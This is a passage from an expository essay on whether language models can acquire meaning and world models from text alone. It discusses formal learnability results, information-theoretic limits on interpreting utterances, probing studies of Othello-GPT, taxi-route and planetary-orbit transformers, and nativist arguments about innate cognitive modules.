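Bender and Koller's Java example leaves out unit tests, which most large collections of code contain. These are short pieces of code that check whether other code works, and they often state what a program should produce. After the line "x = 3", for instance, a test might assert that x equals 3. Bender and Koller agree that a learner could get at the meaning of Java this way, but only if the learner's developers had equipped it to recognise tests, and they count that as partial grounding. In English, a sentence such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" similarly states that two descriptions refer to the same animal, and people tend to say things they believe.

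Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether such clues would be enough for an ideal learner. They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, where the context is the text on either side of it. The learner may name any two expressions and any context, and a perfectly reliable source tells it whether

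⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧.

This helps the learner far more than real text would, because real text contains mistakes and the learner can't ask it questions. Merrill and colleagues chose it to give the learner every advantage.

The learner succeeds if it can *emulate* the language. It must turn each expression into a representation after asking a finite number of questions. A second program, which can't ask questions, must then tell from two representations and a context whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. The same learner must do this for every language in a given class, without knowing in advance which one it faces.

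Their positive result concerns *strongly transparent* languages, in which each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. In a language of sums, for example, 2+6 is worth 8 wherever it appears. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each has the same value as 2+6. It stops at the first yes, "8", and records that string's position in the order. For 4+4, it stops at the same string and records the same position. The search always ends because it eventually reaches "2+6" itself. Since values never change with context, two expressions with the same recorded position have the same value everywhere.

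This learner can identify which sums are equal without having counted anything. It has recovered the relations between expressions, and whether that amounts to meaning depends again on the definition of meaning.

### A language that no finite number of questions can settle

The second result concerns a class of languages based on Python. Each language has a secret number, m, which may be infinite. Each program in the language contains an ordinary number, n, and defines a function, leq(), that returns True if n is less than m and False otherwise. To emulate the language, the learner has to know which values of n give the expressions "leq()" and "True" the same value.

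Suppose the learner asks about n = 10, n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, and the answer is yes each time. The secret number could be infinite, or it could be 1,000,001. The answers would be the same in both languages, so the learner forms the same representations for both. Yet for n = 2,000,000, leq() is True if the secret number is infinite and False if it is 1,000,001. The learner could ask about larger numbers, but no finite number of questions is enough, because a finite m just above the largest number it has tried would always fit the answers as well as an infinite one.

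The task is difficult because the learner has to be right about infinitely many numbers. Merrill and colleagues note that anyone who knows m can run all these programs, and that a learner could find m quickly if n had a maximum. It would ask about the middle of the range, discard half, and repeat. For numbers up to a million, this takes about 20 questions.

The difficulty also probably has little to do with text. A learner that could watch the programs run would be no better off, because each run also shows only whether one value of n is below m. People face the same problem whenever they extend a pattern beyond the cases they have seen. Experience would be better than text only if it revealed m more directly.

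### From Python to English

Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, but they expect a similar limit to hold. In the English version of their construction, one text reads "There is a number. n is less than it" and the learner has to compare the second sentence with "Zero equals one". They also note that English words such as "that" can depend on what is in front of the speaker, which the learner can't find out from the questions in their setup.

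They also consider disagreement between authors. If the learner finds out only that at least one author regards two expressions as equal, even unlimited answers of this kind may not settle whether the expressions mean the same thing. Real text gives a learner more information, since it often shows who is speaking and what else they believe.

English is not strongly transparent. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, illustrate this with Superman, whose everyday name is Clark Kent. "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, if she doesn't know that they are the same person. However, a language can lack strong transparency and still be possible to emulate, and neither the positive theorem nor the negative one covers English.

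Wu and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style network on 819 million statements that one logical formula has the same value as another. The formulas came from an artificial language and included examples such as (T ∧ (¬F)), which means "true and not false". A probe then used the network's activations to judge whether two new formulas had the same value. It was right 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for an untrained network. The network could also work out a formula's truth value without a probe, with 97 per cent accuracy, although its training text never stated that any formula was simply true or false.

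Wu and colleagues then changed the language so that a phrase in one part of a formula could reverse the meaning of T or F in another. The probe's accuracy fell to 79.9 per cent and the network's to 91.1 per cent. Context made meaning harder to learn, but far from impossible. The form of the training text mattered even more. When the text included "a = b" without "b = a", "a = a" and "b = b", the probe did no better than chance.

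They tested in English whether the early language models GPT-2 and BERT represented how a word like "wants" can stop two descriptions of the same person from being interchangeable. Someone may want to meet Yuri Gagarin, her neighbour, without wanting to meet the first person in space, because she doesn't know that he is both. Probes on both models scored close to 50 per cent when the sentences included a second clause to prevent simple shortcuts. Those models date from 2018 and 2019, so the result is weak evidence about what text-only training can achieve now. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Merrill, Wu and others in which models learned aspects of entailment (which sentences follow from which) just from the way words occur together.

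### What a single utterance leaves open

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) uses information theory to study the problem. It takes an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to a workmate, who understands that he should bring one. Somebody who read the word on a scrap of paper could take it as a label, a warning or an answer to a question.

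Let M be what the speaker means, U the utterance and C the context. The context includes everything apart from the utterance itself, such as who is speaking, what they can see and what they have already said. H(M | U) is the average number of bits a listener would still need to identify M after hearing U. It has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The term H(M | U, C) is irreducible ambiguity, which remains even when the listener knows the context. The term I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that only the context resolves. Cheng and Cotterell assume that people usually understand one another, so H(M | U, C) is small and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from missing context.

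A network that sees only the utterance can't contain more information about M than the utterance does. This holds for any way of representing the utterance, however much text the network has learned from. Cheng and Cotterell turn it into a limit on accuracy with a standard result called Fano's inequality. If there are k possible meanings and the listener picks the wrong one with probability e, then

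H(M | U) ≤ H₂(e) + e log₂(k − 1).

Suppose someone corrects the listener after each guess. Telling her whether she was right takes at most H₂(e) bits on average, where H₂(e) is the uncertainty of an event with probability e. When she is wrong, telling her which of the other k − 1 meanings was correct takes at most log₂(k − 1) more bits. Together, these bits must be enough to remove all the uncertainty she started with.

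Suppose there are ten possible meanings and the utterance leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. Since log₂ 9 is about 3.17, an error rate of 0.34 gives 0.92 + 0.34 × 3.17, or about 2. A lower error rate would make the right-hand side less than 2, so accuracy can't exceed about 66 per cent.

A listener can reach that ceiling only if one meaning has a probability of 0.66 and the other nine are equally likely. If the utterance instead leaves four equally likely meanings, the uncertainty is still 2 bits, but the best possible accuracy is 25 per cent. The ceiling can therefore be far above the best achievable accuracy.

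Cheng and Cotterell first checked the formula on artificial languages with ten meanings and fifteen words. Ten words each had a fixed meaning, while the meaning of the other five depended on context. They varied how often speakers used each kind of word, and trained networks to guess the meaning from the word alone. Accuracy rose as the words became more informative and stayed below the ceiling in every language.

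### Dropped pronouns and shades of red

Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the listener can work it out. In one of Cheng and Cotterell's examples, two people have just had dinner together and one asks the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?", leaving out "you". Cheng and Cotterell used 904,996 short lines from television subtitles, of which 20.3 per cent had a dropped pronoun, and tried to identify the intended pronoun from a list of twelve. Their decoders used the activations of six models with between 2 and 14 billion weights. Three models were trained on text alone and three on text and images, but all six received only the line of text as input.

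Cheng and Cotterell's baseline copied the pronoun when the line contained one and otherwise guessed "I". It was right 85 per cent of the time, which means it identified only about a quarter of the dropped pronouns. None of the models did much better, and none reached the theoretical ceiling, which the paper gives as 93 per cent in a figure and 94 per cent in the text. That ceiling is equivalent to identifying between 66 and 70 per cent of the dropped pronouns.

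That ceiling is probably too low for a reader of whole sentences. Cheng and Cotterell count 13 possible forms, the twelve pronouns plus the dropped one, and appear to have calculated the remaining uncertainty from these alone. The other words in a sentence often help identify the missing pronoun. In "Have chewing gum?" the missing word is more likely to be "you" than "I", since people rarely ask others what they themselves have. A model that used such clues well could pass 0.94 without contradicting the theorem. The results suggest, however, that these six models got little help from the other words in the lines. Cheng and Cotterell accept that larger models might come closer to the ceiling.

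Their other test used 38,975 rounds of a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same three colour chips. The speaker describes one, for example as "Darkish red", and the listener has to pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept only the rounds in which the listener succeeded. They then calculated the maximum rate at which a decoder that saw the description but not the chips could place the colour within a set distance of the correct one. For a distance of 0.2, in a colour space scaled from 0 to 1 in each direction, this ceiling was 0.70, and all six models stayed below it.

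The 0.70 isn't a guaranteed limit either. It depends on a trained classifier's estimate of the remaining uncertainty, and a classifier that makes poor use of the words would set the limit too low. The proof also has a gap, because it replaces the true colour with the nearest of several widely spaced reference points and assumes that anyone who gets close to the colour can also name that point. That assumption can fail when the colour is halfway between two reference points.

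For example, a speaker might think of a point on a line from 0 to 1, with all points equally likely, and say "left half" or "right half". A listener who answers 0.25 or 0.75 accordingly is always within a tolerance of 0.25. The proof would use 0, 0.5 and 1 as reference points, and the listener can't tell from "left half" whether the speaker's point is nearer to 0 or to 0.5. For that 1 bit of uncertainty, Cheng and Cotterell's method gives a ceiling of about 77 per cent on the listener's success rate, even though this listener always succeeds. Their limit for distinct meanings, such as those of pronouns, doesn't have this problem.

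### What earlier text and a whole corpus can add

The limit for distinct meanings applies to people as well as networks. A native Mandarin speaker who read one of the subtitles on its own would also have to guess the missing pronoun. So would a model that had learned from pictures, if it saw only the words during the test. The limit restricts what anyone can infer from one utterance out of context, whatever they learned beforehand, so it can't show that learning from text is worse than learning from experience.

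A language model also rarely sees an utterance out of context. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of C, but a model trained on conversations reads it. If T is the earlier text and E is everything else in the context, the uncertainty that context resolves splits again:

I(M; C | U) = I(M; T | U) + I(M; E | U, T).

For a model that reads T, only the last term and any irreducible ambiguity remain. In the case with ten meanings, if the earlier lines resolve 1.5 of the 2 bits, the ceiling rises from 66 per cent to about 94 per cent. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of added context to future work.

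How much remains in E depends on the kind of text. Subtitles are a hard case because the characters can see each other and viewers can see them. Novelists and journalists write for strangers, so they have to put most of what a reader needs into words. The story about Max and his chocolate includes who was in the room and who moved what, so a reader can work out Max's false belief without seeing the scene. Liu and colleagues' theorem requires near-certainty about hidden concepts, which is therefore more plausible for a carefully told story than for a line of dialogue on its own.

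Learning a general regularity is a different problem from working out what one speaker meant. Suppose a researcher who wants to know how many people have shoplifted asks each person to toss a coin in private, say "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. If 60 per cent say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 10 come from the half who told the truth, so about 20 per cent of people have shoplifted. With 10,000 answers, the standard error of that estimate is about 1 percentage point. Yet anyone who said "yes" has only a one-in-three chance of being a shoplifter, and collecting more answers from other people would not change that.

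A corpus of text can work in the same way. A reader may never find out which cup a particular writer had in mind, or why she mentioned it, but millions of sentences can still reveal that cups break when they hit a stone floor. Cheng and Cotterell's H(M | U) measures uncertainty about a single speaker's meaning. Uncertainty about a regularity depends on the whole corpus, and can shrink towards zero while H(M | U) stays the same.

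It shrinks only if the researcher knows that the coin is fair. If the coin never landed heads, the same 60 per cent of "yes" answers would mean that 60 per cent of people had shoplifted, and she couldn't tell from the answers alone which was true. A learner that has only text has the same problem when it doesn't know how often people lie, joke or leave out what is obvious. Bender and Koller note that the distribution of words may not match the distribution of things. Nearly all dogs have four legs, for example, but few people bother to write "four-legged dog". More text of the same kind helps only if people would have written something different had the facts about the world been different.

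## The view that prediction produces shortcuts rather than mechanisms

Even if text contains all the information a learner needs, a network trained on it may not learn the process that produced it. Training only lowers the loss, and a large collection of local rules can lower it almost as far as a faithful model of the process would. Researchers who hold this view expect networks to learn such shortcuts because they are easier to find, and the shortcuts to fail when conditions differ from those in training.

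The computer scientist Benjamin Spiegel defends a strong version of this view in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025). People reject the sentence "The fridge is in the apple" because they know that fridges are bigger than apples. Spiegel points out that a system could reject it without knowing anything about size, if its grammar had a special rule that allowed "The apple is in the fridge" but not the reverse. The system would need a separate rule for every such case, but a network could learn these rules from enough text. He conjectures that language models work by memorising similar but far more abstract rules.

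This view is hard to test on a large language model because nobody can write down the process behind all human text. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on games, street routes and planetary orbits, where they know exactly what produced the data.

### Equal loss, different models

Networks with equal loss can arrange the same quantities differently, but they may also use different rules that happen to agree on the training data. If they do, at least one of the rules will give wrong answers on other data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, relate this to the Rashomon effect, the statisticians' name for many different models performing about equally well on one task.

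An earlier paper, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), gives an example based on the game Connect 4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is legal if its column still has room. Suppose the grid is 1,000 rows high, and a model ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. Every move it predicts is legal on more than 99 per cent of possible boards, because few boards have a full column. If players choose at random among the open columns, a model that counts discs does no better when no column is full, since both models have an average prediction loss of log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, per move. On the few boards with one full column, the counting model's loss is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, which is about 0.22 bits lower than the other model's.

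Vafa and colleagues prove that a model whose next-token predictions were exactly right after every possible sequence would have recovered the rules. But a model that is nearly always right may have recovered very little, because the rules it lacks may matter only in rare cases.

### Finding the board in Othello-GPT

In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times after it is placed.

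Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on lists of Othello moves such as D3 and E3. The network, Othello-GPT, had no information about the board, the colours or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one particular opening move of the four possible and trained again.

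They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, but a probe with an extra layer cut the error to 1.7 per cent. *Agentic Large Language Models* cautions that such a probe might compute the board state itself. However, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on a network with random weights, which suggests that the trained network had already computed most of the board state.

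Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by editing its activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it included. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 for its pre-edit predictions against the same boards. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach.

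Linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. With squares labelled this way, a linear probe was up to 99.6 per cent accurate. Adding a single direction to the activations could flip a disc about as effectively as the earlier, more complicated edits.

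*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how accurately a linear probe could read the Othello board from the moves alone. Given where discs had landed but not which had flipped, a probe for "mine" and "theirs" was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 98.6 per cent when it used the network's activations. A probe for black and white did no better with the activations than with the moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on Othello and found the board layout in all of them.

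### A bag of heuristics

Othello-GPT therefore represents the board and uses that representation, but these experiments don't show how it computes the board state. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), by Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun and colleagues, argued that the model applies many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is roughly "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as that player's". The rule sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers then correct the result.

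Lin and colleagues also listed the 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. In three layers, single neurons or small groups of them detected 75 per cent of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons mainly responded to how far the game had gone, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early on. The network seems to have learned the rule for trapping discs separately for different places on the board, whereas a programmer would write it once. Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that the network had also learned one compact algorithm.

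Several commenters doubted that such a network could do much better, because working out the board one move at a time can take 60 steps and the network has only eight layers. It also can't use its finished board for one move as the starting point for the next. Another commenter observed that even a tidy program for finding legal moves would look like a long series of local checks to someone who saw only the processor. The local rules may therefore be a reasonable mechanism for this architecture. Their performance in unfamiliar games seems a better test than their elegance.

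Later work suggests that the rules explain only part of what the network does. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well with short logical rules. For most squares, ablating the neurons for one pattern cut the matching move's probability to below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.8 per cent when a different pattern made the move legal. The effect is specific but small, so other mechanisms must contribute.

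Nanda and colleagues had already found that, in the second half of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. Yet editing the network's internal board still changed its moves in that half of the game. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats such cases as ones where a world model explains part of a network's behaviour and heuristics explain the rest.

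*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), the latest analysis, adds up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. The total rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent by move 58. Li and colleagues' figure of 0.01 per cent is much lower because it counts only the network's first choice.

The largest failures were in a second network, which Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 championship games. Its first choice was illegal 5 per cent of the time, and a probe could still read the board fairly well. But Vafa and colleagues (2024) found that it often predicted different next moves after two openings that led to the same board. It also performed badly when they replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, while the network trained on random games played almost perfectly. Experts' games include only a small part of what the rules allow, so a network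 can predict them partly by learning what experts tend to do. But the championship network also had far fewer games to learn from, which may explain some of the difference.

*Chess-World-Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern in chess. Models that had to keep track of every piece soon did about as well as they could on new human games, but they continued to make errors on random legal games. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state after each move, did better than a transformer at small and medium sizes.

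### A taxi model and its map

Vafa and colleagues (2024) also trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns. They trained some models on the shortest routes, some on routes that would be shortest if street lengths were slightly different, and some on random walks.

All the models did well by the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and linear probes could identify the taxi's current intersection at least 91 per cent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys.

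Vafa and colleagues then used two stricter tests. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If the intersections or destinations differ, it should identify continuations that are legal after one route but not the other. They also added detours by sometimes replacing the model's choice with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability.

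| Training routes | Number of routes | Same state recognised | Different states told apart | Valid journeys with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Shortest with altered street lengths | 31 million | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

A perfect model would score 1 on both tests. Ten times as many near-shortest routes brought almost no improvement, so the variety of the routes seems to have mattered more than their number.

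Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk model's journeys. It had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers that don't exist. As a check, they made a map from correct journeys with random errors added at the model's error rate, and it looked much more like Manhattan.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside this random-walk model and concluded that its map was good after all. They found a direction in the activations for each intersection, from which they could read the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy for nearly every intersection. When they activated one intersection's direction and gave the model a turn, activation along the direction for the correct next intersection increased the most for 77 per cent of streets. When they edited the activations to move the taxi's represented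 position next to its destination, the model often turned towards it.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to errors in how the model tracks its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, which interfere with each other. On long, unusual journeys, the signal for the current position weakens until a wrong intersection can replace it. The journeys behind the strange map were typically 32 moves from start to destination, compared with 9 in training. Removing the interference cut the probability of an illegal turn by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure. They also inspected 146 pairs of routes from the test of whether the model recognises that two routes lead to the same state. The model represented the right intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

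A model can therefore represent the right variables and still give wrong answers, so a behavioural failure is weaker evidence against an internal model than it first appears. But this reanalysis examined the model that had done best on the stricter tests, and its conclusion may not hold for models trained on shortest routes.

### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force

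F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits would get as far as Newton.

They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, or 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it to predict forces instead, training it further on 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets of our solar system. If it already used something like Newton's law, these few examples should have been enough, but it predicted the remaining forces poorly.

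In a larger test, they used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's force predictions. For five samples of solar systems, it produced five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). When they ran the same program on predictions from a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

A planet's orbit barely depends on its own mass, so the network could not have inferred that mass from the planet's path. The solar-system test avoids this problem because Vafa and colleagues rescaled each planet's forces to a maximum of 1. The network then only had to predict the direction of the force and its 1/r² pattern, and it still failed. The strange formulas are harder to interpret, since a search program returns a formula even when no simple law fits.

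The same paper reports fine-tuning Othello networks on small sets of boards with random labels. The networks tended to give different boards the same label if the same moves were legal on both. This fits Hong's proof that a perfect predictor can discard anything that doesn't affect the next token. But learning to predict moves helped with other tasks. A transformer first trained to predict moves could later tell whether black or white had more discs 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one that started from scratch.

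### How a network can get to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit network's failure to the lack of three inductive biases, or built-in preferences for some solutions over others.

The network lacked spatial smoothness because Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. Neighbouring bins therefore began with unrelated random representations, and the network had to learn which were close together. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of position explained 86 per cent of the variation, and a network can't calculate distances accurately without accurate positions. In a simpler problem, the unexplained share grew with the number of bins V and shrank with the number of training tokens D, roughly as V^1.33/D^1.15. Doubling the number of bins therefore required about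 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using fewer bins helped, and using the coordinates directly as continuous numbers removed the problem.

Continuous coordinates made the predictions unstable. When the network predicted from its own earlier outputs, small errors built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

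Even then, the network did not learn Newton's law until they also imposed temporal locality, a preference for relying on the immediate past. In Newton's mechanics, the next position depends only on the last two positions and the acceleration a:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)².

You can estimate a planet's next position from its last two positions and the force on it. If it moves from 10 to 12 along one axis in one step, and gravity slows it by 0.5 per step, it will next be at about 12 + 2 − 0.5 = 13.5. Liu and colleagues therefore varied how many past positions the network could see. When it saw two, a linear probe could read the gravitational force from the network almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect), but the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). When it saw 100, the probe read the ellipse better (about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). The network that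 saw 100 positions seems to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler would have done.

The long view also gave more accurate predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Lower prediction error therefore favoured Kepler's solution over Newton's. Calling Kepler's solution a shortcut is a little harsh, since the orbits are ellipses, but it would not help predict how a cup falls.

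This is good evidence that the obstacle in the orbit experiment lay mainly in the learner. The data were similar throughout, and the law the network learned depended on how it represented space and how many recent positions it could use. The taxi and Othello results show that the data matter too, since similar networks recovered much more from random routes and games than from expert ones. Liu and colleagues also knew which law they wanted the network to learn, and gave it two positions because Newton's equation needs two. Nobody knows the equivalent setting for everyday physics or for other people's beliefs. The orbit evidence also comes from probes, so it doesn't establish that the network uses the force to make its predictions.

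### Fractured and entangled representations

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Kumar and colleagues, argues that better performance needn't mean better internal representations. It proposes that conventional training tends to produce fractured and entangled representations. A network's knowledge would be fractured if the network learned separately that dropped cups fall, dropped keys fall and dropped phones fall. It would be entangled if correcting what the network predicts about falling phones also changed what it predicts about their prices. The hypothesis grew out of observations in neuroevolution, which develops networks by mutation and selection.

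Ordinary tests could fail to show whether a model has learned a shortcut or a mechanism. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains this in causal terms, noting that two representations can give the same predictions for everything observed so far but different predictions about the effects of an intervention. If language models do learn shortcuts, a model could match people's answers about objects and minds without having anything like a separate system for either.

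Small networks give this view mixed support. Othello-GPT's separate rules for different parts of the board look fractured. But *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) finds structure shared across the model's directions for individual squares and colours, so its representation of the board is more orderly than a list of unrelated facts. The taxi model's representations of intersections are entangled, which contributes to its errors. But they form a largely correct map, and intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions, so many mix-ups are harmless.

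*Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) offers a partial answer to the hypothesis, using small recurrent networks trained to gather evidence about hidden variables. The variables became entangled as evidence accumulated when training changed only the input and output connections, but they stayed separate, as in an ideal statistical calculation, when training changed all the weights. Training therefore doesn't always produce entanglement, though this task is much simpler than predicting text.

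### From one domain to varied text

Learning to predict sequences can produce a working representation of a hidden state, as it did in Othello-GPT, but the championship and orbit networks predicted accurately without forming one. It is much less clear what any of these results implies about a large model trained on varied text.

The successes with games may not carry over to human text, because games are an unusually favourable case. Spiegel notes that a list of Othello moves determines the whole board, while there is no reason to think that a description in words determines the whole physical situation. Game transcripts also contain no lies, jokes or omissions.

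The failures may not carry over to language models either. The orbit network was trained only to predict positions, so nothing rewarded it for representing force in a way that would also work for tides or falling cups. Varied text covers all of these, and often includes Newton's law outright. Othello-GPT also had 25 million weights for a single game, or about 24,000 for each of the 1,036 patterns that make a move legal. Lin and colleagues suspect that this spare capacity let it store many separate rules. A language model has to share its weights among far more subjects, so it benefits more from replacing thousands of special rules with a general one. That seems a fair reason to expect fewer shortcuts per subject, but these experiments don't test it.

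Vafa and colleagues ran two small tests on large language models. In 2024 they gave several models puzzles about who was sitting where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on recognising when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible. In 2025 they gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, and asked for the remaining values. The models mostly did poorly, but the prompt didn't identify the values as forces, so the test measured whether they would infer that Newton's law applied rather than whether they could use it. All these models had gone through post-training and are now well behind the best current models. More direct evidence about human abilities comes from altered false-belief stories and from transformers trained on text generated by known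 causal models.

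## The view that cognitive modules come from evolution and not from data

The orbit network learned to represent Newton's force only after researchers gave it suitable built-in preferences. Nativists, who think that much of the mind's structure is innate, believe that children need built-in help for similar reasons. They think natural selection gave people specialised systems for dealing with objects, other people and language, because a general learner couldn't acquire these abilities from a child's experience.

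### Why a general learner might fail

In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue that a mind with only general-purpose mechanisms could not have evolved, because it couldn't have solved the problems our ancestors had to solve to survive and reproduce.

One argument for this view is that what counts as a mistake varies from one kind of problem to another. In evolutionary terms, having sex with a sibling is a mistake, but so is never helping one. A learner that discovered the first fact and concluded that it should avoid siblings altogether would make the second mistake.

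They also argue that a single lifetime doesn't contain the necessary evidence. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that selection favours helping a relative when

C < rB,

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative and r is how closely they are related, which is 1/2 for full siblings. Suppose that helping her brother would cost a woman 3 units and benefit him by 4. Since 3 is more than half of 4, selection favours refusing. But her mother is equally related to both children, so selection favours mothers who urge her to help whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Her brother has even more reason to urge her. The people around her will therefore teach her the wrong rule, and she can't correct it by watching the results, which take generations to appear.

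Finally, a learner with no idea which features of a situation matter would have too many possibilities to check in time. Thirty yes-or-no features can combine in more than a billion ways.

These arguments are about an animal that has to act on its own experience, and they apply less well to a network that predicts text. Prediction loss gives the network the same measure of error for every subject. The network also learns from text written by people whom natural selection has already shaped. Nobody can observe the long-run genetic effects of helping a cousin, but people write a great deal about what they would do for a brother but not for a cousin. The problem of too many possibilities applies to language models too, but it hasn't stopped them from learning. In 1994, Cosmides and Tooby found it hard to imagine a general computational system that could solve any of the problems on their list,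 which included navigation and social exchange. Models can now handle many of these problems, at least when someone describes them in words.

*Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* separates the claim that a general system can't solve certain problems from the claim that specialised mechanisms solve them better. The second claim is more plausible, for networks as well as minds. Cosmides and Tooby cite vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey should climb a tree to escape a leopard, but look up or dive into the bushes to escape an eagle, so a single call for "danger" would be much less useful. Training might likewise favour separate parts in a network wherever two tasks need incompatible processing, even without evolution.

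### Grammar and early knowledge of objects

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the best-known argument for this view, called the poverty of the stimulus. He argued that children quickly acquire grammatical knowledge they couldn't have worked out from the sentences they hear, so some of it must be innate. Gerrans (2023), in *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets*, gives the example "he said he did not order either pasta or sushi". A child has to work out who the second "he" is, and that he ordered neither dish. Mandarin-speaking and English-speaking children process such sentences in the same way, which Chomsky's followers take as evidence of a shared innate system. Their critics think that what children hear contains enough information for a general learner to acquire this knowledge.

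Language models bear on only part of this dispute. Gerrans cites a 2020 paper by Manning and colleagues, who found that activity inside a network trained to predict words corresponded to grammatical categories that nativists had thought a general learner couldn't acquire. This shows that text contains the information needed to learn those categories. But Chomsky's argument is about how little language children hear, and these networks are trained on far more.

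The main evidence about knowledge of objects comes from infants who can't yet talk. Cosmides and Tooby cite the developmental psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Renée Baillargeon for the claim that, by two and a half months, infants assume that the world contains rigid objects that continue to exist. Infants treat any surface that holds together and moves as a unit as a single object, whatever its colour or texture. They are surprised when one solid object seems to pass through another. Before their first birthday, they distinguish a collision from a similar event in which the objects never touch, and things that move by themselves from things that need a push. They seem to assume that goals and intentions cause the movements of animals and people.

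The age at which knowledge appears doesn't settle whether it is innate. By two and a half months, an infant who is awake for eight hours a day has had about 600 hours to watch objects, so early knowledge of them could have been learned. Experience is harder to credit when babies less than ten minutes old turn towards face-like patterns more than scrambled ones. Knowledge that appears later may still be innate. Cosmides and Tooby point out that babies are born without teeth, but nobody thinks that children learn to have them. Whatever its source, infants have knowledge of objects before they understand sentences about them, so a text-only model would have to acquire it by a different route.

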